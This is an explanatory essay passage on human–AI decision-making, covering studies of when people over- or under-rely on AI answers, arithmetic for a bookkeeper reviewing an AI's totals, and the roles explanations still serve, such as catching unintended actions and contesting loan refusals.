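Answering first doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice either. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people each answer 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. They answered each question first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then with one of six kinds of support. People abandoned 94 of their 203 correct first answers when the AI was wrong, and corrected 200 of their 481 wrong first answers when it was right. Overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, still below the AI's 77.5%.

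In the third round, seeing the AI's confidence levels or written explanations significantly improved people's accuracy. Highlighting what the AI had paid attention to did not, nor did questions from the AI that prompted reflection. Only 18 participants received each kind of support, and the support always came in the last round, so people may have improved partly because they were trying the same question a third time.

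People can also end up defending their first answer. In the puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% when they were most confident. Switching less when more confident is sensible only if confident students were more likely to be right. In the trivia tournament, when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a right answer from the other AI 64.5% of the time.

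Having people answer before they see the AI's answer makes most sense where errors have serious consequences and people know things the AI doesn't, because it records their own view before the AI can influence it.

### When the AI is almost always right

All of this gets harder as the AI gets better. Suppose the bookkeeper's AI now gets 95% of totals right and she accepts 98% of those. In a thousand invoices, she spoils 19 of the 950 right totals. To make up for them, she has to correct 19 of the 50 wrong ones, so she improves on the AI only if her recovery rate is above:

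0.95 × 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.38

At a recovery rate of 40%, she corrects 20. Her review of a thousand invoices then produces one more correct total than the AI would have alone.

People tend to accept more answers from an AI they know to be reliable, but they then have less reason to look for its mistakes. The remaining mistakes may also be hard to see, like the silent defects in agents' code.

An explanation can seem to help in this situation just by being persuasive. If it convinces the bookkeeper to accept everything, accuracy is 95%, compared with 94.6% at a recovery rate of 30%. But she is no longer checking anything, and the firm could get the same result by paying every invoice automatically. Fok and Weld object that in experiments where the AI is much better than the participants, explanations may raise accuracy because people follow the AI more often, not because they understand it better.

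They also object to calling every accepted error over-reliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is the right policy even when it turns out to be wrong. They would judge reliance by whether a person follows the partner more likely to be right, given what the person knows at the time. By that standard, the bookkeeper should accept most totals without checking them and save her effort for the ones where she has some reason to doubt the AI.

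Software can help her choose which invoices to check. Suppose it flags the 100 least certain ones, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. If she checks only those, accepting 98% of the right totals and correcting half of the wrong ones, she introduces one or two errors and fixes 15. Accuracy rises to about 96.4% with a tenth of the work.

Cohen and colleagues did a similar calculation for their puzzles. If they took the AI's answer when its probability was clearly higher than the next option's, and the student's answer otherwise, they would have been right 69.5% of the time. Students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves were right 60.5% of the time. The 69.5% figure is calculated from existing answers, and nobody has tested the rule on new puzzles.

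### What explanations are then still for

An AI that rarely makes mistakes can still do something the user didn't intend. If a bookkeeper asks it to pay everything due this week, it may add up every invoice correctly but include one she is disputing with the supplier. Its accuracy on totals wouldn't reflect this error. If it showed her a list of the planned payments, she could spot the disputed invoice in seconds, because she knows which ones she meant to pay.

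Explanations can also help people learn. If an AI is better than people at spotting fraud, its reasons might teach the bookkeeper to notice signs she has been missing. She could use that knowledge when the AI is unavailable or in cases it handles badly. The pooled experiments provide little evidence about this, because they measure performance on the task and not what people can do afterwards.

Finally, people may want an explanation so that they can contest a decision. Fok and Weld mention a provision in EU data protection law that they describe as a "right to explanation" for automated decisions with serious consequences. If a bank's AI refuses an applicant a loan, knowing that the AI is right 95% of the time does not help her contest the refusal. She has far more reason than a bank employee to check the decision, and she may know that the AI has confused her with someone else.

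An applicant refused by a bank's AI needs an explanation that is convincing and gives the reason the AI used. If the bank tells her that her income was too low when the AI refused her because of another person's unpaid debt, she may spend weeks collecting payslips and then be refused again.
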